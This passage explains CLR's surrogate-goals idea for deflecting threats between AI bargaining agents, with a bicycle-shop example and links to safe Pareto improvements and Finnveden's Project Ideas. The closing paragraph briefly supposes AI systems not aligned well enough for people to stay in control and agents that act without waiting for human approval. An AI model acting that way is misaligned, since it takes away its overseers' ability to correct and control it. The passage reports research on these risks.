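Other research tries to make threats less harmful by changing the agent that receives them. The Center on Long-Term Risk (CLR), a research organisation, is concerned with conflicts in which AI systems might carry out extremely damaging threats. CLR's *Using surrogate goals to deflect threats* (2018) proposes that an agent add a "meaningless" goal to the things it cares about. According to CLR's *Surrogate goals and safe Pareto improvements*, Caspar Oesterheld suggested the idea in unpublished work in 2016, and Tobias Baumann named it in a blog post in 2017.

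For the bicycle shop, it might work like this:

1. The shop creates a worthless web page and designs its sales agent to care about the page slightly more than about a damaging review.
2. A buyer's agent that wants to make a threat now has more reason to threaten the page than the shop's reputation.
3. The sales agent concedes as much as it would have conceded to a threat about a review.
4. If it refuses and the buyer's agent carries out the threat, the shop loses only the page.

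The surrogate goal reduces the damage from threats that fail, but the shop still gives up $25 when a threat succeeds. The sales agent must also treat the page as important in its decisions, and buyers must believe that it does, or they will keep threatening to leave bad reviews.

Surrogate goals are one kind of safe Pareto improvement, a change in how agents bargain that leaves every side better off whatever strategies they started with. *CLR's safe Pareto improvements research agenda* notes that surrogate goals arguably work only if they are in place before any other bargaining commitments, so someone who waits too long to commit could lose the opportunity. Similarly, Schelling notes that people who try to avoid threats by showing that they will not listen have to do so before the other side has committed itself.

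A surrogate goal is part of an agent's design, so people would decide beforehand how the agent should respond to all threats rather than approve or refuse particular ones. Forethought's *Project Ideas* (2024), by Lukas Finnveden, also considers changes made in advance. One of its proposals is to influence the dispositions of AI systems in case people fail to align them well enough to stay in control. An approval requirement would be of little use then, because it depends on the agent waiting for an answer.
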